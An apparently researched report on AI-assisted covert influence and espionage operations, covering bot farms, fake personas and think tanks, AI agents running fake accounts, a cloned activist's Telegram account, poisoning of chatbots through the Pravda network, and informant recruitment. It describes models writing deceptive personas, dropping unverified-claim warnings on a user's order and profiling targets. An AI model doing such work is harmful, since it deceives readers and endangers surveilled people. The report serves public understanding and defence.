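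The software behind them was called Meliorator. According to a joint advisory published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, users worked from a control panel named Brigadir. One tab held the false identities, called "souls", and another held the automated actions a soul could take, called "thoughts". A second program, Taras, carried out these actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Media Uses AI-Powered Software to Spread Disinformation* adds that Meliorator fitted the topic and framing of each message to the type of person the bot posed as. Bots could also repeat false stories spread by other bots. The advisory covers the tool's use on X and predicts that its makers would extend it to other networks.

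The Record reports that US authorities linked the software to a deputy editor-in-chief at RT, the Russian state broadcaster. RT went off the air in the United States in early 2022 and wanted another way to reach people. The Justice Department and The Record both describe a state operation, but they differ on the role of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Justice Department says that RT developed the bot farm and the FSB operated it. The Record says more cautiously that the FSB had access to the software and could use it for its own goals.

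AI's known role in Meliorator, which the US government called "AI-enhanced", was mostly to create the profiles. Meliorator's "thoughts" were scenarios, which suggests that a person had decided most of what a bot would do before it acted.

In its first threat report, in 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for clients with interests in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims. The operators kept a structured record for each persona so that it would behave consistently, and they designed the personas to answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm.

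This saved the operators a lot of work. Someone running 100 accounts by hand has to read thousands of posts and decide which ones to answer, which takes longer than writing the replies. People still chose the clients, the political goals and the characters. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operators seem to have cared more about keeping a steady presence. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled state campaigns but could not confirm that any government was a client.

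### What GoLaxy advertised

Axios reported on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University analysed nearly 400 pages of these documents and published their findings in *The New York Times* in August 2025. The documents describe a system that collects social media data to build a psychological profile of each target. The system then produces personas that can hold a conversation suited to the target's beliefs and weak points, and adjusts them as the target responds. The documents also show that GoLaxy had gathered profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

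If the system works as described, it would have every layer of a persona, including memory, and would tailor each persona to one reader. That is far from certain, because a company's papers can include sales pitches, plans and prototypes as well as finished products. The profiles of Americans are evidence that GoLaxy collected data. Benson and Goldstein concluded that the company had been active in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but they did not find that it had run a campaign in the United States.

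GoLaxy denied building a bot network or a psychological profiling tool, and said it had done no work on elections. But after reporters contacted the company, it began removing references to its national security work from its website, which makes the denial less convincing. The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy wanted to sell such a system, and fair evidence that it had built parts of it. To show that the personas could hold convincing conversations, someone would need to match the system's output to real accounts and read the replies.

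### Supposed Americans with high electricity bills

OpenAI was able to do that kind of matching for "Data Center Bandwagon", the campaign it traced to a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked for short English comments in which Americans from various backgrounds blamed data centres for their electricity bills.

Their material was more technical than most people worried about a bill would write. One request was for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power plants bid to be available when demand is highest. The users based these comics on a regional newspaper's reporting, and accounts on X posted them next to links to real news stories. The hashtags included #capacityauction and, oddly for a campaign against data centres, #datacentersuccess.

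The same users also targeted a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the United States. They posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, and had ChatGPT write messages encouraging the YouTuber to talk about the failures of US policy. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. The personas didn't need followers of their own, because the YouTuber already had an audience and only had to be convinced that viewers wanted to hear more criticism of America.

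The group also used ChatGPT to write code that automated logins on several platforms, pull usernames out of text and format data for spreadsheets. In a work report about Facebook, the users described a plan to give each persona a believable daily life, start with lifestyle and professional content, and then have the accounts interact so that their messages seemed popular. They also planned to pay for advertisements and keep spare accounts. The posts that OpenAI published were on X, so it isn't clear whether the group carried out its Facebook plan.

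The personas in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign were less developed. Users requested comments in bulk, with short character limits and a casual tone, in English, Italian, Japanese and Chinese written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. They also requested cartoons about US tariffs that could show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. Some of the accounts that attacked OpenAI did have a personal story about how the supposed theft of their ChatGPT data had harmed them. But these accounts dated only from late 2025 and had few posts and few or no followers, so there was little reason to believe them.

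One "Tech and Tariffs" account had also shared images attacking Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos Jr. that had appeared in an earlier operation of Chinese origin. OpenAI did not treat this as proof that the same people ran both. Anyone can copy an image, so shared material is weak evidence that accounts are connected.

OpenAI found little genuine engagement with either campaign. Both could produce text easily, but people had no reason to follow their accounts.

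### AI pundits

Some invented people do attract an audience. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026), an investigation for the research firm Graphika, found more than 300 accounts and channels with AI-generated commentators on world affairs. About half used a recurring cast of invented experts who discussed geopolitics, technology, gold and silver. More than 140 YouTube channels used deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of real people) to impersonate commentators such as Rachel Maddow, an American television host, and Douglas Macgregor, a retired US Army colonel. Viewers subscribed, commented and asked questions.

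Most of the YouTube videos were labelled as altered or synthetic, but Sadek and Turner saw no such labels on the other platforms. The labelled videos are a borderline case between a fake persona and an openly automated account, because viewers could learn that the speaker was artificial but not who had written the script. A label does little for viewers who don't notice it, and some people who asked an invented expert for advice may well have thought the expert was real.

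It's unclear whether any government was involved. Much of the commentary was factual, though criticism of the West and praise for China kept coming up. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that the channels belonged to one network, but they thought the channels probably shared a system for producing videos. They suggested that some operators wanted to make money from views.

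Profit seems the better explanation for much of this activity. One invented pundit appeared on 154 channels, so often that social media users turned the character into a meme. A covert operation that wanted its commentators to look independent would be foolish to reuse one so often, while a spammer would have little reason to care. The pro-China slant doesn't rule out a profit motive, because predictions of American decline may get a lot of clicks. By the time Graphika published its findings, more than 200 of the YouTube channels were gone, some removed for breaking the platform's rules.

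### Doppelgänger's October accounts

DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns. Doppelgänger has mainly pursued quantity. Meta describes the campaign's work since late 2024 as "brute force", with many simple advertisements coming from accounts that have no audience and hardly any personality. The campaign's activity on Meta's platforms stopped in late January 2026, resumed in March with Hungary as a new target, and was targeting France and Germany again by late May.

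The October 2026 wave on X, which Alethea documented, used slightly more elaborate characters. More than 50 accounts, most with women's names, posed as Israelis or French voters. All were created on 6 and 7 September. Between 7 and 9 October, each posted a single short message in the first person, in bursts timed to the second. A supposed Israeli woman wrote that she kept a bag packed by the door so she could flee to the airport. Others said they feared that Democrats had abandoned Israel, or complained that President Macron preferred distant wars to French people in need.

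More than 1,000 other accounts then spread these messages. Nearly all had the default profile picture and a handle made from a common first name, a surname and four random characters. Those that Alethea sampled were all created within eight and a half hours on 5 October. These accounts quoted the original messages without adding text, and posted the quotes as replies to popular posts by politicians, news outlets and celebrities. A few older accounts with photos and biographies did the same, and Alethea suspects the operators had bought them.

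A single account posted only about once every 14 minutes, but the whole group produced some 80 quote-posts a minute. Alethea estimates that the group made at least 150,000 over the three days, which is plausible because that would take about 31 hours at 80 a minute. Only about 38,000 were still visible on 10 October, after X had suspended many of the accounts, so most of the total is estimated rather than counted.

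Some of the messages linked to copies of three real news sites, Israel's *Walla!* and France's *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*. The operators had registered the copies' web addresses on the same day in May 2025, 17 months before this campaign. They spent far longer preparing the sites than preparing the fake personas meant to share them.

The clearest use of AI in this wave was a picture of a donkey, the symbol of the Democratic Party, tearing up an Israeli flag. The operators may also have used a language model for the messages, but they could easily have written 50 short posts without one. Accounts opened in bulk, empty profiles and timed posting are older than ChatGPT. Even so, the wave spread more posts than most of the AI-assisted campaigns in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports, though few real people responded to any of them.

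### Accounts run by AI agents

In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that groups linked to China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to run networks of fake accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* recounts the investigation, which relied partly on US officials. The groups downloaded and adapted open-weight Chinese models, then used them to run hundreds of agents. The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled in the profiles, posted and coordinated their messages. The officials said this was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

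Before the agents started, people chose the country, the audience and the political aim, and adapted the models so that the agents would get past the platforms' checks on new users. After that, according to the officials, the agents needed little prompting. Meta more carefully describes the automated systems it has seen as involving "minimal human intervention per unit of output". Human work per comment can be very low even if a team spends weeks on a system, provided the system then writes a million comments.

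The best account of how people and AI agents divided the work comes from Maor Sellek, a co-founder of the Israeli company IntelEye. The company is based in Tel Aviv, and its founders used to work for the spyware maker NSO Group. Sellek said that IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents running on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to post comments. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and Sellek admitted that the agents weren't very successful.

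The accounts posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's October election. Sellek said this was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. Posting for both sides fits that explanation, since a campaign for a single client would normally support only one. Even so, IntelEye tested its agents on real voters without their consent and deceived those who read the comments. ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) reports that Sellek conceded the company should have told the platforms.

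The Iranian campaign is harder to judge. Its accounts posed as Americans in large cities, shared political memes and criticised Republicans, and they had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta removed what is probably the same network. That network had 79,400 followers on Instagram, and its personas claimed to live in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. The personas tagged journalists and politicians and proposed working together on content.

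But Meta's network had only 35 accounts, which one or two people could run by hand. Meta describes human operators and says AI made some of the content, but it doesn't mention agents. US officials may know more, or the agents may have had other accounts elsewhere. For now, the public has only the officials' word for how independent the Iranian agents were. There is even less evidence about China, because officials said little more than that the Chinese group had experimented with the same approach.

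AI agents might eventually run as many accounts as Doppelgänger while giving each one the detail of a carefully built persona, because an agent can remember conversations and reply to people across many accounts. No public case has clearly shown this yet. IntelEye's many agents got few results, and although the Iranian accounts had followers, there were only a few of these accounts.

### The cloned activist

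The most detailed persona in Anthropic's 2026 report imitated a real activist and was not run by a state. People working for the Mojahedin, the exiled Iranian opposition group, had a shared AI agent clone the activist's personal Telegram account. They gave Anthropic's model about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style from, and told it in Persian that it was now him. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, some of them inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, none of the contacts realised they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

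This would have been harder with an invented person, because the activist already had a biography, a long posting history and friends who trusted him, none of which AI can produce quickly. The model only had to do the writing and keep track of the conversations.

The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Separately, they collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, job, politics and history of arrest. The impersonation accounts once sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The conversations were infiltration as well as covert influence, because the operators used the activist's friendships to get close to people who had not chosen to talk to them.

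There is no evidence that a government directed or paid for the Mojahedin's operation, and the group has its own reasons to seek supporters in Iran. The operation looked much like a state's, because the group's media staff had an approval committee, managers who reviewed the work, and contracts. But the case is better evidence of what an organised group can do with a commercial model than of what any state has done. A security service that seized a dissident's phone would have the same materials: the old messages, the contact list and the account itself.

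Anthropic does not say whether the activist knew about the clone. If he had agreed to it, the model's role would have been closer to ghostwriting than impersonation. His contacts would have been deceived either way, and the risk to them was serious because Iran severely punishes links to the Mojahedin. Someone who thought he was arguing about politics with a friend may have been leaving a record of contact with a banned organisation.

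## Fake think tanks, journalists and witnesses

The Mojahedin's operators reached people in Iran by using one activist's friendships, while other operations use an institution's reputation. People somewhat trust a research centre, a magazine byline or a speaker at the United Nations before they check anything, and an operator can't gain that trust just by generating more text.

Source laundering means passing a state's message through other outlets or people so that it looks independent. It can be very simple. In March 2026 DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, described a Romanian channel that translated material from sanctioned Russian sources and republished it for Romanians on TikTok and Telegram. Other operations use more intermediaries, some of whom don't know where the message began.

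### From Russia to a school in Lima

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Russian operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, who led a drive for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Ukrainian nationalists admire him, but his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs.

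The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported on one event, and a Polish publication then covered it. In response, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. By then, the message that Ukraine was spreading extremism in Latin America had a real school, a local news outlet and a politician behind it.

People did most of this work. The operators chose a subject that already divided Poles and Ukrainians, teachers put on the event, and journalists wrote it up. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly saw the operators use ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases did not see them create campaign material. They also used it to translate and edit. A Spanish speaker could have written the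 email to the schools in ten minutes without ChatGPT.

OpenAI confirmed that the articles and the politician's response were real, but the evidence for the fake email comes mainly from the operators' own reports, in which they exaggerated other successes. The Polish article also appeared on the website of *Myśl Polska*, a nationalist weekly that has often taken Russia's side, so its editors may have needed little persuading. OpenAI still rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, because a political figure had responded in public. The rating doesn't show that the story changed anyone's mind about Ukraine.

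### The Social Research Center

OpenAI calls the Russian operation "Dark Clark", after a fake persona, Mia Clark. The operators apparently used this persona to control the Social Research Center, which described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Lautman writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) that "Clark" hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports, and the evidence suggests they did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

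This is an odd thing to pay for if the main aim is to damage Ukraine's reputation. The operators may have wanted a respectable cover to use later, or a way to meet experts who would have refused an interview with a Russian agency. Honest staff are useful for both because they have real careers and contacts, and can't reveal a sponsor they don't know about.

The method is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI compared the centre to a 2020 operation, linked to the Internet Research Agency, that posed as an independent news outlet. The outlet, Peace Data, hired freelance journalists who didn't know who was paying them.

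AI had a larger role in Dark Clark's forgeries. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials felt they had to deny them.

The operators also claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Earlier reports had linked both to Politology, a network that grew out of the Wagner Group's political work and that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has reportedly taken over. The claims are only weak evidence that Politology ran Dark Clark, because the operators also took credit for things they hadn't done. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology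 too, but rivals might do that as well as employees who wanted to find out what outsiders knew. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both.

### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel, filled its website mostly with copied articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles linked to the site's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author.

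The list of experts included Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that it also included at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. The site listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that some of the listed scholars had died before the institute existed.

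One article, on migration, carried the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist. Its real authors included Kate Hooper of the Migration Policy Institute. OpenAI thinks the false attributions were meant to hide where the articles came from. In this case a mix-up seems at least as likely, since the two names are similar and the site presented Howell as an expert at the same institute. After OpenAI published its report, the site changed the name to Hooper's.

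Copying good research helps an operation make its own material credible. A visitor who reads a competent article on migration has some reason to trust the site's own "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia. The institute published country reports based on the index, many of which attacked governments that support Ukraine. One compared France to a safe whose contents were "being sold off in parts". An index also spreads easily, because people can quote a country's score without learning who calculated it.

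Users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the site on five platforms, and replies inviting real Substack users to follow it. OpenAI's models did not write the articles or the country reports. The users told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. One user also generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including a German one called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"). The promotional posts got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

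The operators made many language mistakes, although Brandt argues that AI let them work in several languages without the errors that used to expose such campaigns. ChatGPT can fix such errors only if someone asks it to. An article on the site called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light, and a Telegram channel that posed as American promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

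According to Meta, the operators also tried to put fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic research platforms, where scholars would have been more likely to see them than on a little-known site. A handful of real people in Israel also seem to have submitted articles and attended conferences on the institute's behalf. They may have been partners, or as unaware as the researchers in Latin America. OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

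### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operators in "Bogus Bylines" invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries, and pitched articles to outlets that already had readers, so they didn't need a website of their own. Most of the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran. This was a change from the activity in OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025), where users had generated articles for outlets that investigators had already linked to Iranian operations.

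OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names, in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. That total includes syndicated copies, so the operators probably wrote fewer pieces. Some articles didn't need an editor's approval. For example, one persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site where anyone can publish without prior review. The operation had more success with Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NBC News. The outlet has since removed their author pages.

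The operation used ChatGPT to polish the long articles, draft the pitches to editors and write internal reports. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets, and that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

Linvill is probably right about the English, but people were placing articles by invented authors well before ChatGPT. An article excerpted by the Social Science Research Council describes a network of at least 19 fake personas that placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications in a year. The pieces praised the UAE and called for a tougher line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. Citizen Lab found that Endless Mayfly, an earlier Iran-linked operation, had also published articles under its personas' names on other people's sites. A defector from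 the Mojahedin told The Intercept (2019) that a team in Albania wrote as a single invented commentator, Heshmat Alavi. If the pro-UAE network could place more than 90 articles in a year without a language model, AI has probably done more to make good English easier to produce than to increase the number of articles that editors accept.

Small newsrooms are easy targets because they need free articles. Vanguard, a Nigerian media group, and 26 other websites published articles by "Godsin", a fictitious author exposed by investigators at Code for Africa. Vanguard removed the articles after Code for Africa contacted it.

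An editor could have caught at least one of the Iranian personas from its social media profiles alone. "Ervin B. Hoskins" claimed to be an American freelance writer, but screenshots described in Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) show that X listed the persona's account as connecting through a West Asian Android app, and Instagram listed its account as based in Iran.

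The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies. One of the outlets that took their articles had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. Few of them will have read any one article, but the operators were much more likely to be read there than on their own accounts. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm and could not identify who ran it. The Iranian government is the obvious suspect, but nobody has shown that it paid for the campaign.

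### Radio Lengo Songo and the Russian writing desks

Russian operators in the Central African Republic had a radio station. Anthropic thinks the Russian speaker it banned there was Politology's local media coordinator. In July 2026, All Eyes on Wagner published its own investigation of Politology's use of ChatGPT and Claude in the country. According to Lautman, All Eyes on Wagner had found invoices for subscriptions to both.

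The coordinator produced daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts on 98.9 FM in the Central African Republic. People chose the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into briefings, scripts, graphics and posts. Most of this material favoured the country's government and the Wagner Group, and attacked France and the local opposition. The scripts presented all of it as the work of a local station.

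The operators then wanted the national broadcaster to carry the material, which would sound to listeners like ordinary national programming. In exchange for airtime, they offered places on SputnikPro, a Russian state training programme for foreign journalists. Claude could write the script, but the script got on air because of the training places, which only the Russian state could offer.

The coordinator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the coordinator switched to stories based on anonymous sources. The operation also used original design files to forge documents from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry.

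Outlets launder open propaganda from Sputnik or RIA Novosti when they repeat it as if they had confirmed it themselves. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users had used Claude to write for Sputnik and RIA Novosti. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, gave Claude local news, polling data and posts by the Moldovan opposition, and had it write articles in Russian. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti. A network of Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated them, so readers could easily think that several newsrooms had checked the same story. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the same user spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu.

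In one of the state-media cases, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. An editor could have deleted the warnings just as quickly, but Claude saved time on translation and rewriting, which Anthropic thinks let one employee produce far more than before. An employee of another state-owned outlet used Claude to write on-screen captions, headlines and voiceover scripts, based partly on material from the SVR and the defence ministry. At least some of this text went on air.

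Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude. The one exact match it showed from Sputnik Moldova was a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. The large audiences of Sputnik and RIA Novosti are a poor guide to how many people saw the AI-assisted articles.

Operators can also fake interest from independent outlets. The Russian operation "Stop News", apparently the work of a marketing company, used ChatGPT to write articles and video scripts for sites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. Its videos featured an AI-generated newsreader. In 2024 OpenAI rated the operation Category Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators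 had exploited technical flaws to add material to the British sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

### Three Iranian propaganda bodies

The official plans of some Iranian state bodies include laundering their messages through other people. A user at the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization told Claude that the role of Iran's cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director" of its stories, meaning that the attaché chooses the message and finds someone else to deliver it. The user's planning documents set out a nine-part programme of influence abroad.

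A second user worked with the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in north-east Iran. The office ran a "cognitive warfare" command room out of a seminary in Mashhad. At its content factory, Manjanegh ("Catapult"), dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. The factory also paid to spread this material through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. The operation used AI but still needed a large human staff to make the message look like the opinion of many different people.

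The third body, the Bina Cultural Observatory, attributed false claims to RAND, Brookings and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, all well-known American research organisations, during the 2026 war with the United States and Israel. This takes less work than building something like the Burke Institute, because these organisations already have a reputation. It is also easier to expose, since the real institution can deny publishing the claim.

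All three users had Claude write the manuals, persona systems and campaign plans that a staffed office would normally produce. Claude also helped turn government intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, though the plans called for 20. But Anthropic documented distribution mainly on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app whose users are mostly in Iran, through channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards. The plans are good evidence that these bodies wanted to reach foreigners, but there is little evidence that many foreigners saw the results.

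### Testimony for the Human Rights Council

The operator whom Anthropic linked to UAE officials wanted to reach a much smaller audience. Accredited non-governmental organisations can address the UN Human Rights Council, so a state that controls one can present its message there without being named as the source. This matters more when UN experts have criticised the state, as they had the UAE over Sudan.

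The operator copied the Swiss human rights group and used the identity of a real Sudanese one for the testimony. Claude wrote the two speeches for the Council's 62nd session, and it isn't clear whether either speaker knew who had ordered them.

Someone working for an outside government chose the words of a Sudanese witness's speech and barred any mention of that government. Ghost-writing is common in diplomacy and usually harmless, but a witness's speech carries weight only if the witness is speaking independently.

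The operator ran Claude as a persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. In every session, Claude received a standing file of instructions that gave the aim as dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. This let one person keep several kinds of work consistent across hundreds of sessions. The work included profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament, files on journalists, and dossiers on the UN experts. An internal report described the social media network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset". On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted nearly identical graphics that linked the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood to instability in the region.

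Anthropic's overview says the testimony was delivered, while its case account leaves the result unconfirmed. Both could be accurate if the two people read out the speeches and Anthropic doesn't know who was listening. But the case account says only that the operator intended to have the testimony delivered. The UN posts video of the Council's public sessions, so anyone with the two names could quickly check whether they spoke. Until somebody does, it is safer to treat delivery as unconfirmed.

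### Storm-1516 and CopyCop

Some Russian operations also invent witnesses. One, which Microsoft calls Storm-1516, has been active since 2023. It often starts with a video in which a supposed whistleblower or victim describes a scandal that never happened. A fake news site writes up the video, and influencers share the article as news. In September 2024, a woman in one of these videos claimed that Kamala Harris, then running for US president, had left her paralysed in a hit-and-run. The story appeared on the website of a made-up San Francisco television station.

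Many of the fake news sites belong to a network that the security firm Recorded Future calls CopyCop. An American, John Mark Dougan, runs it from Russia. A language model writes most of the articles by rewriting stories from real news outlets with a political slant, and some of the early articles still contained the instructions to the model. The rewritten articles mostly serve to make a site look like a working news outlet, so that an invented scandal doesn't stand out as the only thing it has published.

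Recorded Future found that by 2025 CopyCop was running modified versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 on its own servers, so OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to report much about it now. The network added more than 200 sites that year, aimed mainly at the United States, France and Canada.

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, has tied Dougan and Storm-1516 to 32 false stories with more than 67 million views in 16 languages. These are views of posts, including views by people who scrolled past, laughed or came to debunk the claim. The total is still far higher than for most AI-assisted campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed. Much of the difference probably comes from influencers who already had followers.

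Storm-1516 was still active in 2026. In February, French officials blamed it for a false story on a copy of the news site *France-Soir* that tied President Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The operation has also put real journalists' names on invented articles in countries including Romania, Moldova, Germany, Armenia and Norway. A stolen byline is more likely to pass a quick search than an invented one, because the search finds a real reporter with years of work. But the reporter can object, as *Le Monde* journalist Audrey Parmentier did when she said publicly that she had nothing to do with the content published under her name.

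### The Pravda network and chatbots

A chatbot can also seem like an independent source for a state's claims. People who would distrust a Russian website may accept the same claim from ChatGPT or Gemini, especially if they don't check where the chatbot got it.

Researchers suspect that this is one purpose of the Pravda network, a large group of websites launched in April 2022. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russian Disinformation 'Infects' AI Chatbots, Researchers Warn* reports NewsGuard's finding that the network covered 49 countries and dozens of languages. The sites produce no original content. Their millions of articles republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, including the false claim that the United States runs secret bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine. VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Crimea. The sites attract few human readers, so the operators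 probably publish this much either because they want search engines and AI systems to find it or because they are paid by the article.

A claim can get from these sites into a chatbot's answer in two ways. Developers train language models on text from the web, so a claim that appears on thousands of pages could affect what a model learns. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and may find a Pravda page and repeat the claim. The search route is easier to study because the chatbot often shows its links, and easier to block because a developer can exclude the sites from search results without retraining the model.

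In January 2025 Dougan, a Russian propagandist, told an audience in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark is evidence that the idea was circulating in Moscow. It isn't evidence of what TigerWeb intended, because Dougan isn't known to run the Pravda network.

In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. All ten repeated some of them, and about a third of the answers contained a false claim. A June 2024 NewsGuard audit that used false stories from Dougan's sites found almost the same rate, 32 per cent.

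In a study that the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* published later in 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found much smaller effects. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The chatbots tended to refer to these sites on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered. The researchers call these gaps "data voids" and think they explain the references better than successful manipulation of the models does.

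Much of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard tested only claims it knew the network had spread. It put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but the academic figures are a better guide to what an ordinary user would have seen, because most people don't ask a chatbot to write Russian propaganda. Both sets are from 2025, and developers have replaced many of the models since then.

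Neither test can show that the Pravda network caused a false answer, because state media and influencers had published the same claims first. A developer could check whether the network influences answers through search by running the same questions with its sites excluded. To check whether it influences them through training data, the developer could train two small models, one with the Pravda pages and one without.

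An operator can create a data void by making something up, which makes the data-void explanation less reassuring. When Storm-1516 invents a scandal, the only articles about it for the first few hours are fake, so a chatbot that searches the web then will find nothing else.

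## Recruiting and cultivating targets under a false identity

An operator can also use a fake think tank or pose as a journalist to get close to someone who knows something useful. The aim is to get information or access to an account, and one success may be enough. In this form of infiltration, the operator stays outside the target organization and works through someone with access, unlike the North Koreans who get remote jobs under invented names.

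Recruitment usually has five stages. The recruiter looks for people who might have access to the information the state wants, then judges what might persuade one of them, such as debts or a grievance. The recruiter then contacts that person under a false identity, builds trust, often by paying for harmless work, and finally asks for a document, a name or a password. The order can change, for example when someone answers a fake job advert and so makes the first contact, sending a CV that describes where they work and what they know.

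AI companies have caught people using their models at all five stages. The evidence is best for the early stages, because users research targets and draft first emails in the chat window. It is weakest for the last stage, where users have drafted and translated offers of money for secrets, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown that any of these recruiters' targets handed over secrets.

### Uyghur units in the Syrian army

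Uyghur fighters joined Syria's new army after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. China considers their units terrorist groups. The China-based user whom Anthropic banned wanted informants who could report on the fighters. Anthropic calls this the most operationally mature of its surveillance cases.

The user copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, using software other than Claude. Claude then turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, matched accounts that the same people held on different platforms, and mapped those people's networks. The user was looking for people in Syria, not necessarily soldiers, who might be able to reach the Uyghur units.

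The profiles recorded signs of money trouble, separation from family and disillusionment. These suggest different approaches: cash may tempt someone in debt, while someone who has lost faith in a movement may just want to talk about it. Claude also scored candidates by how approachable they seemed. The user also had a list of targets with relatives in Xinjiang, but only someone working with China's domestic security services could put pressure on those relatives.

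Claude helped plan an approach that lasted several days. It wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies, and advised the user on what to do next during conversations. The user also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the messages for dialect, military terms and their likely effect on the target.

Having a model review messages it wrote is an easy form of quality control, but the check isn't independent, because a model that gets a local expression wrong when writing may well miss the same mistake when reviewing. Anthropic considers the outreach credible, though the people who received the messages would be better judges.

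The user offered money for reports on the units. Claude put the results into a format that Anthropic suspects the user meant for a case officer, an intelligence officer who manages informants.

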